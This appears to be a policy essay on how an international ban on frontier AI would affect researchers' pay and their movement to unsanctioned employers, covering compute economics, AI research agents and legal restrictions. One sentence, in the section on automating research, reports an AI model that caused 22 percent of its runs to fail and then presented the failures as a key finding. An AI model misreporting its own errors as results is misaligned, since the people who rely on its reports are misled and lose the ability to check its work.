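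The best-known universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while others recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to keep this work physically separate from anything that used federal money. Foreign collaboration also helped. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

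Because Furman and colleagues counted papers, their results don't show how many scientists left the field or returned to it. Newcomers could have written some of the later papers. Many laboratories could switch to animal or adult stem cells, so Furman and colleagues rejected research on those cells as their main comparison group.

The switch to related research is a better guide to what would happen under an AI ban than the recovery is, since private money can't get around a law that forbids the work itself. Output also fell in 2001, before the new policy could have affected many publications. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged researchers. Some AI researchers might likewise change fields while governments were still negotiating the treaty.

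Others might look for a place with looser rules. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* found relatively high mobility among stem-cell scientists, particularly in restrictive states. BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* describes a survey in which stem-cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical researchers to have received job offers, especially from abroad, though an offer doesn't mean that someone moved. More recently, ITIF, an American technology-policy institute, reports that 13 percent of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of funding changes.

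### Whether departures are a loss

Some departures would not set the project back. In the earlier market example, a sole employer hired 1,200 researchers where competing companies had hired 2,000. The project would have no place for the other 800, so any work they did at a university or an applied AI company would be a gain compared with leaving them idle.

If the project lost people it wanted to keep, the harm would depend on how easily it could replace them. If only a few hundred people can lead a very large training run, losing ten of them could delay the project for months. A supporter of slower development might accept that delay, but would have more reason to worry about losing the people who test and secure the models.

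When people left the project, public research wouldn't always gain their skills. A security engineer who moved to a trading firm, for example, would contribute little to it. Under MacAskill's rules, a pre-training specialist who moved to a university could publish better algorithms, which would help other scientists but also anyone trying to build a frontier model illegally. MIRI's rules would reduce that danger by keeping much of the specialist's best work out of public research.

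The case for encouraging people to leave is clearest for alignment researchers who don't need the newest models. The project would lose some of their help, but it could still read their published work. Governments would also gain frontier AI experts who didn't depend on the project for a salary, and would need them to judge whether its safety claims were true.

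## What a researcher is worth without frontier compute

The bargaining examples used an assumed figure for a researcher's value to the employer, such as $10 million a year. That value depends partly on how many chips the employer has. Someone who knows how to choose data for a giant training run has to test ideas with experiments, and an employer with few chips can't run many. No employer gains by paying more than a researcher adds, so computing power limits what either the project or an unsanctioned employer could sensibly pay.

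### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements if plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a haulage firm with ten lorries and two drivers can make only two deliveries at a time. Two inputs are substitutes if either can largely replace the other. Researchers and chips would be substitutes if careful thought could replace most experiments, and complements if nearly every idea needed a large test.

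The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily an employer can substitute compute for researchers. If pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-conscious employer raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. Researchers and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is zero, the employer needs them in a fixed ratio, like lorries and drivers.

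The standard formula with a constant σ is

F = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where F is research output, K is compute, L is the number of researchers and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^a × L^(1−a). One more researcher adds (1−a) × (F/L)^(1/σ).

Suppose a is 0.5 and a researcher at a well-equipped laboratory is worth $10 million a year, with units chosen so that K and L both equal 1 there. Now suppose the laboratory loses most of its chips but keeps all its staff.

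| Elasticity of substitution | Full compute | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | $10 million | $330,000 | $3,900 |
| 1 | $10 million | $3.2 million | $1 million |
| 2 (substitutes) | $10 million | $6.6 million | $5.5 million |

With σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the compute, F is 1 / (0.5/0.1 + 0.5), or 0.18. Output falls by 82 percent, but the researcher's value falls to 0.18², about 3 percent of what it was. Most of the staff are waiting for chips, so one more person adds little output. With σ = 2, the same researcher keeps more than half their value even with a hundredth of the compute.

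### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Assuming each company chose the cheapest mix of people and chips, they measured how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

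They then measured compute instead by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make people and large experiments almost perfect complements.

The two versions disagree because models grew so fast. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which happens only when computation and researchers are substitutes. But the cost of a single experiment near the frontier rose faster than pay. If computation is measured in experiments, companies spent a growing share on it as its relative price rose, as firms do when inputs are complements.

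The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of each company's training compute, a ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also uncertain. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, though it may draw the line between the two differently.

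The first estimate is also not very stable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the point under which researchers and compute count as complements. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of their pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

In the example, a researcher with a hundredth of the compute would be worth $6.7 million if σ were 2.58 and nothing if it were zero. Governments therefore can't use these estimates to work out how much a researcher would be worth to an employer with few chips.

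*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a successor that Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, calls the earlier findings inconclusive and offers no new estimate. It suggests that companies randomly give some teams more people and others more compute. A cheaper option it suggests is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The survey might not reveal much, because doubling the staff in the example raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2, and few managers could guess their own progress that precisely. Asking about a 90 percent cut in compute would separate the two cases better, since output would fall by 82 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 57 percent if it is 2.

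Whether the larger training runs in MacAskill's plan would make researchers more valuable also depends on which version is right. If raw compute matters, tripling a project's compute for both experiments and final runs would make each researcher more valuable. If near-frontier experiments matter, it would leave their value unchanged, because each experiment would also have to be three times as large.

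### How much of the research AI already does

Whitfill and Wu's assumption that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025 is no longer reasonable. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models choose experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems, such as selecting training data. Each model decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same coding agent ran each experiment on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

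Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score, the model would need about 17. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for one by a human. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

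The problems were better defined than most frontier research, since each came with a quick, reliable score. In a smaller trial that withheld the scoring method, two older models were roughly half as efficient. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did any of the human ones, so the test provides little evidence about who is better at inventing.

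Models do less well when nobody has defined the problem for them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on their own organisation's everyday work, and the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November with newer models, in which none of the six tested met the employee standard.

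Choosing what to study also remains difficult for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time.

The companies describe a similar division of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to a summary of OpenAI's figures by The Rundown AI, a newsletter.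 Each active experimenter ran a record number of experiments in August, but OpenAI also had more compute by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

Researchers at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. The 60 percent in *TASTE* measures agreement with expert opinion, so the two tests' results are not directly comparable.

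### If agents replace researchers

If agents could do everything a researcher does, adding nine agents for every person would increase the research staff tenfold without adding chips for experiments. Compute per researcher would fall to a tenth, so the middle column of the table applies. A person worth $10 million would be worth $6.6 million if people and chips are substitutes, but $330,000 if they are complements.

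The price of an AI agent would also limit pay. If the project could get the same work from an agent for $500,000 a year, it would have no reason to pay a person more. A researcher who could earn $1 million in applied AI would leave, and the project could use an agent instead. But the same agents could probably do much of the applied work too, so that salary might not last.

A sole employer would be in an especially strong position. It would need fewer people, they could not take their skills to a legal rival, and they could not credibly threaten to resign if an agent could replace them the next day. The project might still want people to check the agents' work. It would have good reason to employ them, since it exists for safety and current models make mistakes, but it could probably choose from many more qualified people than it needed.

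### If a few people direct many agents

Pay could instead rise for the people who remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better AI shrinks the share of tasks that require people, but as long as some remain, the rest of the research depends on the people who can do them.

Suppose a line of research produces results worth $3 million a year and uses $1 million of computing for experiments. Someone who runs one such line is worth $2 million a year. If agents then take over four fifths of the work, using $200,000 of computing per line, the same person can run five lines. Each line now nets $1.8 million, so this person is worth $9 million a year.

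Without a rival bidder, the researcher would keep only part of the gain. If the bargaining share is 0.3, as before, and the alternative is a $1 million job in applied AI, a $7 million increase in the researcher's value would raise pay from $1.3 million to $3.4 million.

Even that assumes such people are scarce. Suppose the project has $1 billion of computing a year. Without agents, this supports 1,000 lines of research and 1,000 researchers. With agents, each line uses $1.2 million of computing, so the project can run 833 lines and needs only 167 people. Each could ask for a great deal if only 167 people can do the job. But if all 1,000 can, the project could replace anyone who asked for more with one of the 833 researchers it no longer needs, and pay could fall to little more than what the applied job pays.

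The project might not want to automate this far if it paid its researchers little. In the example, by switching to agents, it loses 167 lines of research, together worth $500 million a year, and saves 833 salaries. The switch is worthwhile only if researchers earn more than about $600,000 each. A sole employer that holds pay below this would have less reason to replace people than a company paying millions.

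As of December 2026, senior researchers are probably closer to directing agents than to being replaced by them, because models are still weak at choosing problems and judging results. People whose main skill is writing code or tuning well-defined experiments are closer to being replaced. But governments would probably need years to negotiate a treaty, and if OpenAI meets its target for 2028, agents could already be doing much of the senior work too by the time the project opens.

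### Small teams still need chips

Agents would let employers do more with fewer people, including any group trying to build a frontier model outside the project. In the example, 20 people with agents could run 100 lines of research that once needed 100 people. They would still need the original $100 million of computing for experiments, plus $20 million for the agents. An outside group would therefore need to recruit fewer specialists but buy or hide 20 percent more computing.

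Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. That is a tenth of the average OpenAI employee's stock. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that rate in researchers' usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Three or four more doublings would bring the median researcher's agents to about $1.5 million a year.

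Choosing experiments better could save some compute. If the 2.3-fold advantage that AI agents had over human experts in *TasteVal* applied to frontier work, a team using those agents with a hundredth of the project's compute could achieve as much as human experts with one forty-third. This may overstate the saving, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured time saved on one chip, which isn't the same as needing fewer chips. The project could also use the same agents, or better ones it had trained itself, so the gap between the team and the project might not narrow at all.

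Small teams would gain most if experiments on a few chips reliably predicted what works at full size. They could then discover better training methods with agents doing most of the work. They would still need enough chips for the final training run to turn those methods into a frontier model.

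## Unsanctioned employers: what they would have to pay and who would go

Researchers who wanted to do frontier work outside the project could turn to an unsanctioned employer. The markdown on their pay would give such an employer room to outbid the project. But the employer would also have to compensate them for the risks and hardships of working there, which depend heavily on the employer.

### Three kinds of unsanctioned employer

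A state outside the treaty could run a frontier programme openly. Its staff would break no local law and could live there with their families under their own names, though their home countries might still prosecute them. In a post defending its draft treaty, MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues that researchers who move to a state outside the treaty to do forbidden work need to know that they risk arrest.

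A member state could run a secret programme while claiming to obey the treaty. Scher compares this to a secret Manhattan Project. Most of the staff would probably be the state's own citizens, and their employer would be the government that ought to prosecute them. Officials might tell them that the work was legal.

A private group would be breaking the law without a government to protect it. Scher has in mind academics and other researchers with few resources, some of whom might act out of ideology. He expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI.

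### What a researcher would demand

For unsanctioned work, a researcher's reservation wage has four parts:

reservation wage = legal pay + lost benefits + expected punishment + cost of exile or secrecy

In the earlier bargaining example, a researcher earned $8.6 million a year when a rival company could bid for them and would earn $3.7 million at the project. Suppose a non-party state offers this researcher a job. Taking it would mean giving up a pension and later lawful jobs worth $1 million a year. The researcher would also face a 10 percent chance each year of a punishment they would pay $20 million to avoid, which is equivalent to an expected loss of $2 million a year. Living abroad with no safe way to visit home is as bad for them as losing another $2 million a year.

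The reservation wage is therefore 3.7 + 1 + 2 + 2, or $8.7 million. It would be $13.6 million if legal pay were still $8.6 million, because each dollar the project saves on a researcher's pay lowers the reservation wage by a dollar. The researcher is worth $10 million a year to a well-equipped laboratory, so an unsanctioned employer with similar equipment could afford $8.7 million but not $13.6 million.

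The table compares the three kinds of employer. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Non-party's open programme | Member state's secret programme | Private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal pay | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Lost benefits | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected punishment | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Exile or secrecy | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reservation wage | 8.7 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| Reservation wage if legal pay were 8.6 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 17.6 |

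The secret state programme is the cheapest because its staff can stay in their own country and have little reason to fear its courts. A non-party could also save money by hiring its own citizens back. If the researcher in the example came from that country and was happy to return, the reservation wage would no longer include $2 million for exile and would fall to $6.7 million. Many leading researchers have such ties. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It proposes a lawful partnership of such countries, which could "call home" researchers with good salaries and important work. A non-party could make the same appeal.

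An unsanctioned employer could recruit former frontier researchers for less than the project's own staff. One who earned $1 million in applied AI would have a reservation wage of only $6 million, if the other costs were the same. In the earlier market example, a sole employer left 800 such people without a frontier job. The MIRI team wants governments to fund places in safer research for former AI developers, partly because this would make them more expensive for rogue states to hire. A place that paid $2 million would raise the reservation wage to $7 million.

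Some researchers wouldn't go at any price. The formula assumes enough money can make up for any drawback, but people who believe an uncontrolled frontier system could kill their families wouldn't build one for $100 million. Others would refuse to break the law or to leave a sick parent. Some researchers, though, might go for less than their legal pay. Someone who thought the ban was wrong, or whose best idea the project's committee had turned down, might see the chance to do the work as a benefit. Raising pay at the project would do little to keep that person.

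### Who went in past cases

In 1946, when the reserve clause still tied American baseball players to their teams, the wealthy Mexican businessman Jorge Pasquel tried to hire them for the Mexican League. According to *Jorge Pasquel* (Guerrieri), he offered Ted Williams $100,000, more than twice what Williams had earned with the Boston Red Sox, and Hank Greenberg $120,000. Stan Musial was making $13,500. *The Mexican League raids and the temptation of Stan Musial* (Appel, 2014) puts the offer to him at a $50,000 signing bonus plus $125,000 over five years, which averages $35,000 a year. All three refused.

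Young (2017), in *From Mexico to Quebec*, counts 22 major-league players who went to Mexico. The sixteen major-league teams had roughly 400 places, so about one player in twenty left. Many of the 22 had poor prospects at home, because about a thousand major-league players were returning from military service and wanted their jobs. The New York Giants had offered Danny Gardella $5,000, and their manager threw him off the team after the two quarrelled. He signed in Mexico for $8,000 plus a housing allowance. The pitcher Sal Maglie expected to make as much in his first year in Mexico as in five years with the Giants.

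Baseball's commissioner, Happy Chandler, banned the players for five years unless they returned by the start of the season. He later said the penalty had to be severe enough to deter others who wanted quick money. The players broke a private league's rule and did not risk prison, so the case probably overstates how many people would defy a criminal law.

Pasquel's promises also proved unreliable. He cut the pitcher Max Lanier's pay from $20,000 to $10,000. Most of the players were back in the United States by 1948, with the ban still in force. Chandler lifted the ban in 1949, two years early, while several of them were suing. A frontier researcher who had fled abroad would have even less protection against a pay cut, since going home could mean arrest. Sensible recruits would therefore want much of their money in advance.

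Players who stayed at home gained from the Mexican offers. Vern Stephens played two games in Mexico and then returned to the St. Louis Browns with a raise of $4,500, according to Time. Musial's salary rose to $31,000 in 1947, and the team owners introduced a minimum salary, a pension plan and a 25 percent limit on pay cuts. An unsanctioned AI employer could likewise push up pay at the project without hiring many people. But a researcher couldn't use an illegal offer as openly as Stephens used his, because they might lose their security clearance for mentioning it.

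More than a dozen former US intelligence operatives took a larger legal risk by working on Project Raven, a surveillance operation for the United Arab Emirates. Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters revealed the operation in *Inside the UAE's Secret Hacking Team of American Mercenaries* (2019). Analysts earned more than $200,000 a year and some managers more than $400,000.

They didn't all set out to break the law. An American contractor employed them at first, and they understood that the US government had approved the work. The operation later moved to an Emirati company, and the Americans had to join it or go home. Some left, but Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst, stayed until she discovered that the team was also spying on Americans. A secret AI programme in a member state could draw people in the same way, through a lawful job that gradually became unlawful,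 so that they never faced the single, clear choice that the formula describes.

In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them to settle US criminal charges. They also accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances, but none went to prison. The payments averaged about $560,000, or seventeen months' pay for someone earning $400,000 a year. Most of the team faced no charges, so the expected fine was small compared with the pay.

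China's effort to build its own machines for making advanced chips is the closest of the three cases to frontier AI. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers built a prototype. In 2019 China began recruiting semiconductor experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000 and help buying a home. The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists. They had valuable knowledge and few professional ties to lose, and many were returning home.

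Reuters doesn't give the number of former ASML staff, but people with knowledge of the project said it would have been nearly impossible without them. They worked under strict conditions and used false names even among colleagues, some of whom they already knew from ASML. Punishment from abroad seems to have been a weak deterrent. In a separate trade-secrets case, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019, but he declared bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing.

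The prototype has produced extreme ultraviolet light since early 2025 but had made no working chips by December 2025, largely because the team couldn't get optics as good as those of ASML's German supplier. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In a later report, Reuters still described the machine as years from production.

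In both the baseball and the lithography cases, many of those who went had little to lose at home. The signing bonuses in China also show what a determined state has considered a generous offer. A bonus of $700,000 would hardly interest someone earning $3.7 million a year, but it is about three years' take-home pay at the top of the UN's professional scale.

China has attracted few foreign AI researchers so far, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers who worked on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Pay may be part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000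 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after allowing for living costs. If China stayed outside the treaty and the project paid junior researchers on the UN scale, most of that gap would disappear.

### Why a few departures could matter

The MIRI team worries about what it calls talent flight. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful moving to a state outside the treaty would greatly help that state's programme. The states they left would lose expertise and might also lose confidence in the treaty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that inspectors would want to interview researchers regularly about their work, but couldn't interview those who had moved to an uncooperative state.

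This danger can be serious even when the average researcher is very unlikely to leave. Suppose the world has 5,000 frontier researchers and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of joining an unsanctioned employer in a given year. A survey would find that 99.9 percent are loyal, but the expected number of departures is five. The chance that nobody leaves is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one departure is 99.3 percent. Even if each researcher had only a 0.01 percent chance of leaving, the chance of at least one departure would be 39 percent.

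This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but people often leave together. Eight of the 22 players who went to Mexico came from the New York Giants, and many of the specialists who left ByteDance's model unit went to Tencent. Suppose the 5,000 researchers would leave only in teams of ten, and each team has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving in a given year. The expected number of departures is still five a year. The chance that anyone leaves falls from 99.3 to 39 percent, but when people leave, at least ten go at once.

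The group could be even larger if many people left for the same reason, such as a pay cut or a scandal. If nobody left for nineteen years and 2 percent of staff left in the twentieth, the average would again be five a year. But the project would lose 100 people in that one year, after its staff had long seemed completely loyal.

Group departures matter more if frontier work needs a full team. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers, although it had plenty of chips and data. If an unsanctioned employer needed 20 people and researchers left independently of one another, the chance of 20 leaving in the same year would be less than one in a million. The employer would need about four years to hire that many, even if every defector joined it. If researchers left in groups, all 20 could leave in a single bad year.

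The calculation also treats all 5,000 researchers as equally useful, but current pay suggests that some are far more useful than others. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts the pay of the top researchers above $30 million a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues get. If only 150 people can lead a frontier training run, the upper end of David Luan's estimate, the chance of losing at least one of them is 14 percent a year, or 78 percent over ten years.

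But Epoch AI also explains why pay may exaggerate differences in ability. A slightly better model can win a huge market, so companies will pay a great deal for a slightly better researcher. An unsanctioned employer that only wanted a working frontier model might do nearly as well with someone a little less talented. Stars would then be less critical than their pay implies, and the project would have more people whose departure could do harm. They may also be hard to identify in advance. Maglie left for Mexico as a minor player and later became one of the best pitchers in the major leagues.

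The small number of researchers also makes unsanctioned employers easier to detect. Barnett points out that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret programme unnoticed. Both this advantage and the danger of researchers leaving for unsanctioned employers would shrink if AI agents took over most of the research.

### What an employer with few chips could offer

The MIRI team's main reply to the worry that researchers would leave is that they can do little without chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. A non-party could still rent chips in member states, but inspectors would monitor how it used them. Its own chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. A researcher who moved there might be well paid but would have few chips to work with.

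This would also limit what the employer could sensibly pay. In the earlier example, cutting a laboratory's chips per researcher to a tenth reduced a $10 million researcher's value to between $330,000 and $6.6 million, depending on how well people can substitute for chips. The researcher would demand $8.7 million, so a business would not make the offer. A government might, because it could value a frontier model for military reasons. If people and chips were moderately substitutable, the researcher would be worth $3.2 million to a business, and a government that valued the research three times as highly could pay more than $9 million.

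The example also describes a laboratory that keeps all its staff after losing most of its chips. An employer with 1 percent of the project's chips and 1 percent of its staff would have as many chips per researcher as the project, so by the same formula the researcher would still be worth $10 million. The formula leaves out the final training run, which needs many chips no matter how few people work on it. Chip controls therefore work mainly by keeping an employer's chips below the number that run needs.

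Whether they could do that depends on how many chips escape monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. By its estimate, investigators would trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. According to the paper, a facility as powerful as 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult, though not impossible, to conceal. By MIRI's calculations, such a facility could reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's plan, in about four months. One with a tenth of the chips would need more than three years.

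At mid-2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. Ten researchers would cost $87 million a year if each had a reservation wage of $8.7 million, or $136 million at $13.6 million each. An employer able to buy that many chips could easily afford either, so higher pay at the project would do little to stop a rich state determined to hire ten people. It would do more to stop an employer with a tight budget, or a government that offered only what it considered a normal salary for a scientist.

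Chip controls would also do little against a large state that stayed out of the treaty. Abecassis and colleagues put China's AI computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 231,000 H100s, against 1,079,000 for the United States and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. China would also hardly need defectors, since it had 40.6 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2025, up from 27.1 percent in 2022, according to a Carnegie China study cited in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The MIRI team accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips must join. Its reply is much stronger for a small country outside the treaty that has neither the chips nor the researchers.

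Even there, some useful research needs very little computing. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher with eight chips would often not know which methods were worth using.

Epoch AI doubts that companies can make up for having a tenth of their rivals' compute. They can hire brilliant people, copy their rivals' methods or train on the output of their rivals' models, but the leaders also have brilliant people and can copy in return. This is good evidence that a small unsanctioned employer would stay behind the project, but weaker evidence that the treaty would keep people safe, since a system could be dangerous without being the best in the world.

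Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slower rate, an employer with a hundredth of the chips it needed would have enough after about four years. But those rates reflect the work of an entire industry. If the ban cut research effort to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the wait would be about 42 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. The MIRI team concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the treaty's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take a poorly equipped state many years. Defectors could shorten that time by looking for more efficient training methods long before their employer had enough chips to train a frontier model.

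## Keeping people by restriction or by payment

Governments could keep researchers from joining unsanctioned employers by forbidding it or by paying them enough to stay. The proposals rely mostly on forbidding it. Restrictions also cost money, because people want extra pay for a job that limits what they can do afterwards.

### What the proposals would restrict

MAGIC would rely on secrecy duties backed by criminal penalties, non-compete clauses and "lifestyle monitoring" of its staff. Hausenloy and colleagues compare the monitoring to checks at nuclear facilities, which cover employees' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections.

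The non-compete clause is poorly suited to keeping people from unsanctioned employers. Companies normally use one to keep staff from joining a lawful competitor, and MAGIC would have none. An employment contract would be unlikely to deter someone who was already willing to commit a crime by building frontier AI elsewhere. The clause would mostly affect law-abiding people who wanted lawful jobs working on AI close to the legal limit. It might stop some of MAGIC's methods from spreading through such jobs, but it would also leave MAGIC's scientists with worse options elsewhere, which would make it easier to underpay them.

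Article IX of MIRI's draft would have each member state make restricted research a crime, with punishments severe enough to deter it. For the worst cases, Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed death or imprisonment for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. They also suggest that members could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

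Article IX would let governments monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who had ever done restricted research, or who now worked in a neighbouring field. American and Chinese officials could interview them, possibly with someone from the interviewee's own government present to prevent misconduct. In the version published by If Anyone Builds It, the treaty's agency would do the interviews. Auditors could also work inside risky organisations, such as former AI companies.

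According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the draft's ban on assisting forbidden research would bind citizens of member states anywhere in the world. The team would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the US government already does with staff of some research offices.

Monitoring would be much easier for a small group. Suppose monitoring wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people each year, and five of the 5,000 frontier researchers are about to defect. Watching those 5,000 would produce about 50 false alarms a year. Scher and colleagues put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000, and watching that many people would produce about 700. Even if monitoring caught all five defectors, more than 99 percent of the people flagged in the larger group would be innocent.

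### How similar restrictions have worked

In October 2022 the United States restricted what "US persons" (citizens, green-card holders and anyone living in the country) could do for China's advanced chip industry. They now needed a licence to support chip development or production at certain Chinese plants. *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) said that hundreds of executives might have to choose between their citizenship and their job. According to *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* (Cao), several had worked in the American chip industry and become citizens before returning to China.

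Companies reacted at once. NextShark's *Biden’s new export curbs place many Chinese Americans at risk* quotes an internal letter in which ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, even indirectly, while it worked out which plants the rule covered. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, changed citizenship instead of leaving. The company's annual report for 2024 listed Yin as a Chinese citizen, while earlier reports had listed Yin as American.

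The first version of the rule worried many chip companies and researchers. Export Compliance Daily quotes an official saying a later update would "refine and better focus" it. The update exempted most people who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. The rule was still in force in August 2026. It can apply even when someone doesn't know whether a Chinese plant makes advanced chips, according to the text in eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations.

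This is encouraging for MIRI's ban on assistance, since a legal threat made companies act within days. But the people affected mostly lived and worked openly and had families, and many had employers who wanted to obey. A state outside the treaty would not help to enforce the ban, and it could offer researchers a new passport, as Yin's case suggests. Member states could apply the ban to former citizens too, but they would still have to catch anyone who broke it.

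After Project Raven, the US Congress also barred people leaving certain sensitive intelligence posts from working for any foreign government for 30 months, unless they got a waiver. It later made the ban permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia. Former staff must report such work for five years, and breaking the rules can lead to up to five years in prison.

There is little public evidence on how well this works because the jobs are secret. Retired military personnel also need permission to work for foreign governments. Records the Washington Post obtained in 2022 show that more than 500 had taken such jobs since 2015, and that the government had approved about 95 percent of requests. A permission system can therefore let most people go, and the government can still learn who is going if they ask for permission.

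### China's travel limits on AI staff

China has gone further by restricting travel. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. Two co-founders of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, could not leave China while the government investigated Meta's purchase of the company.

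New national rules followed on 15 September. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, explains that ministries can stop citizens who break technology-export rules from leaving the country if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. This kind of ban has no fixed time limit. The authorities must normally explain a ban in writing but can keep it secret for national security reasons, in which case an engineer might learn of it only at the airport.

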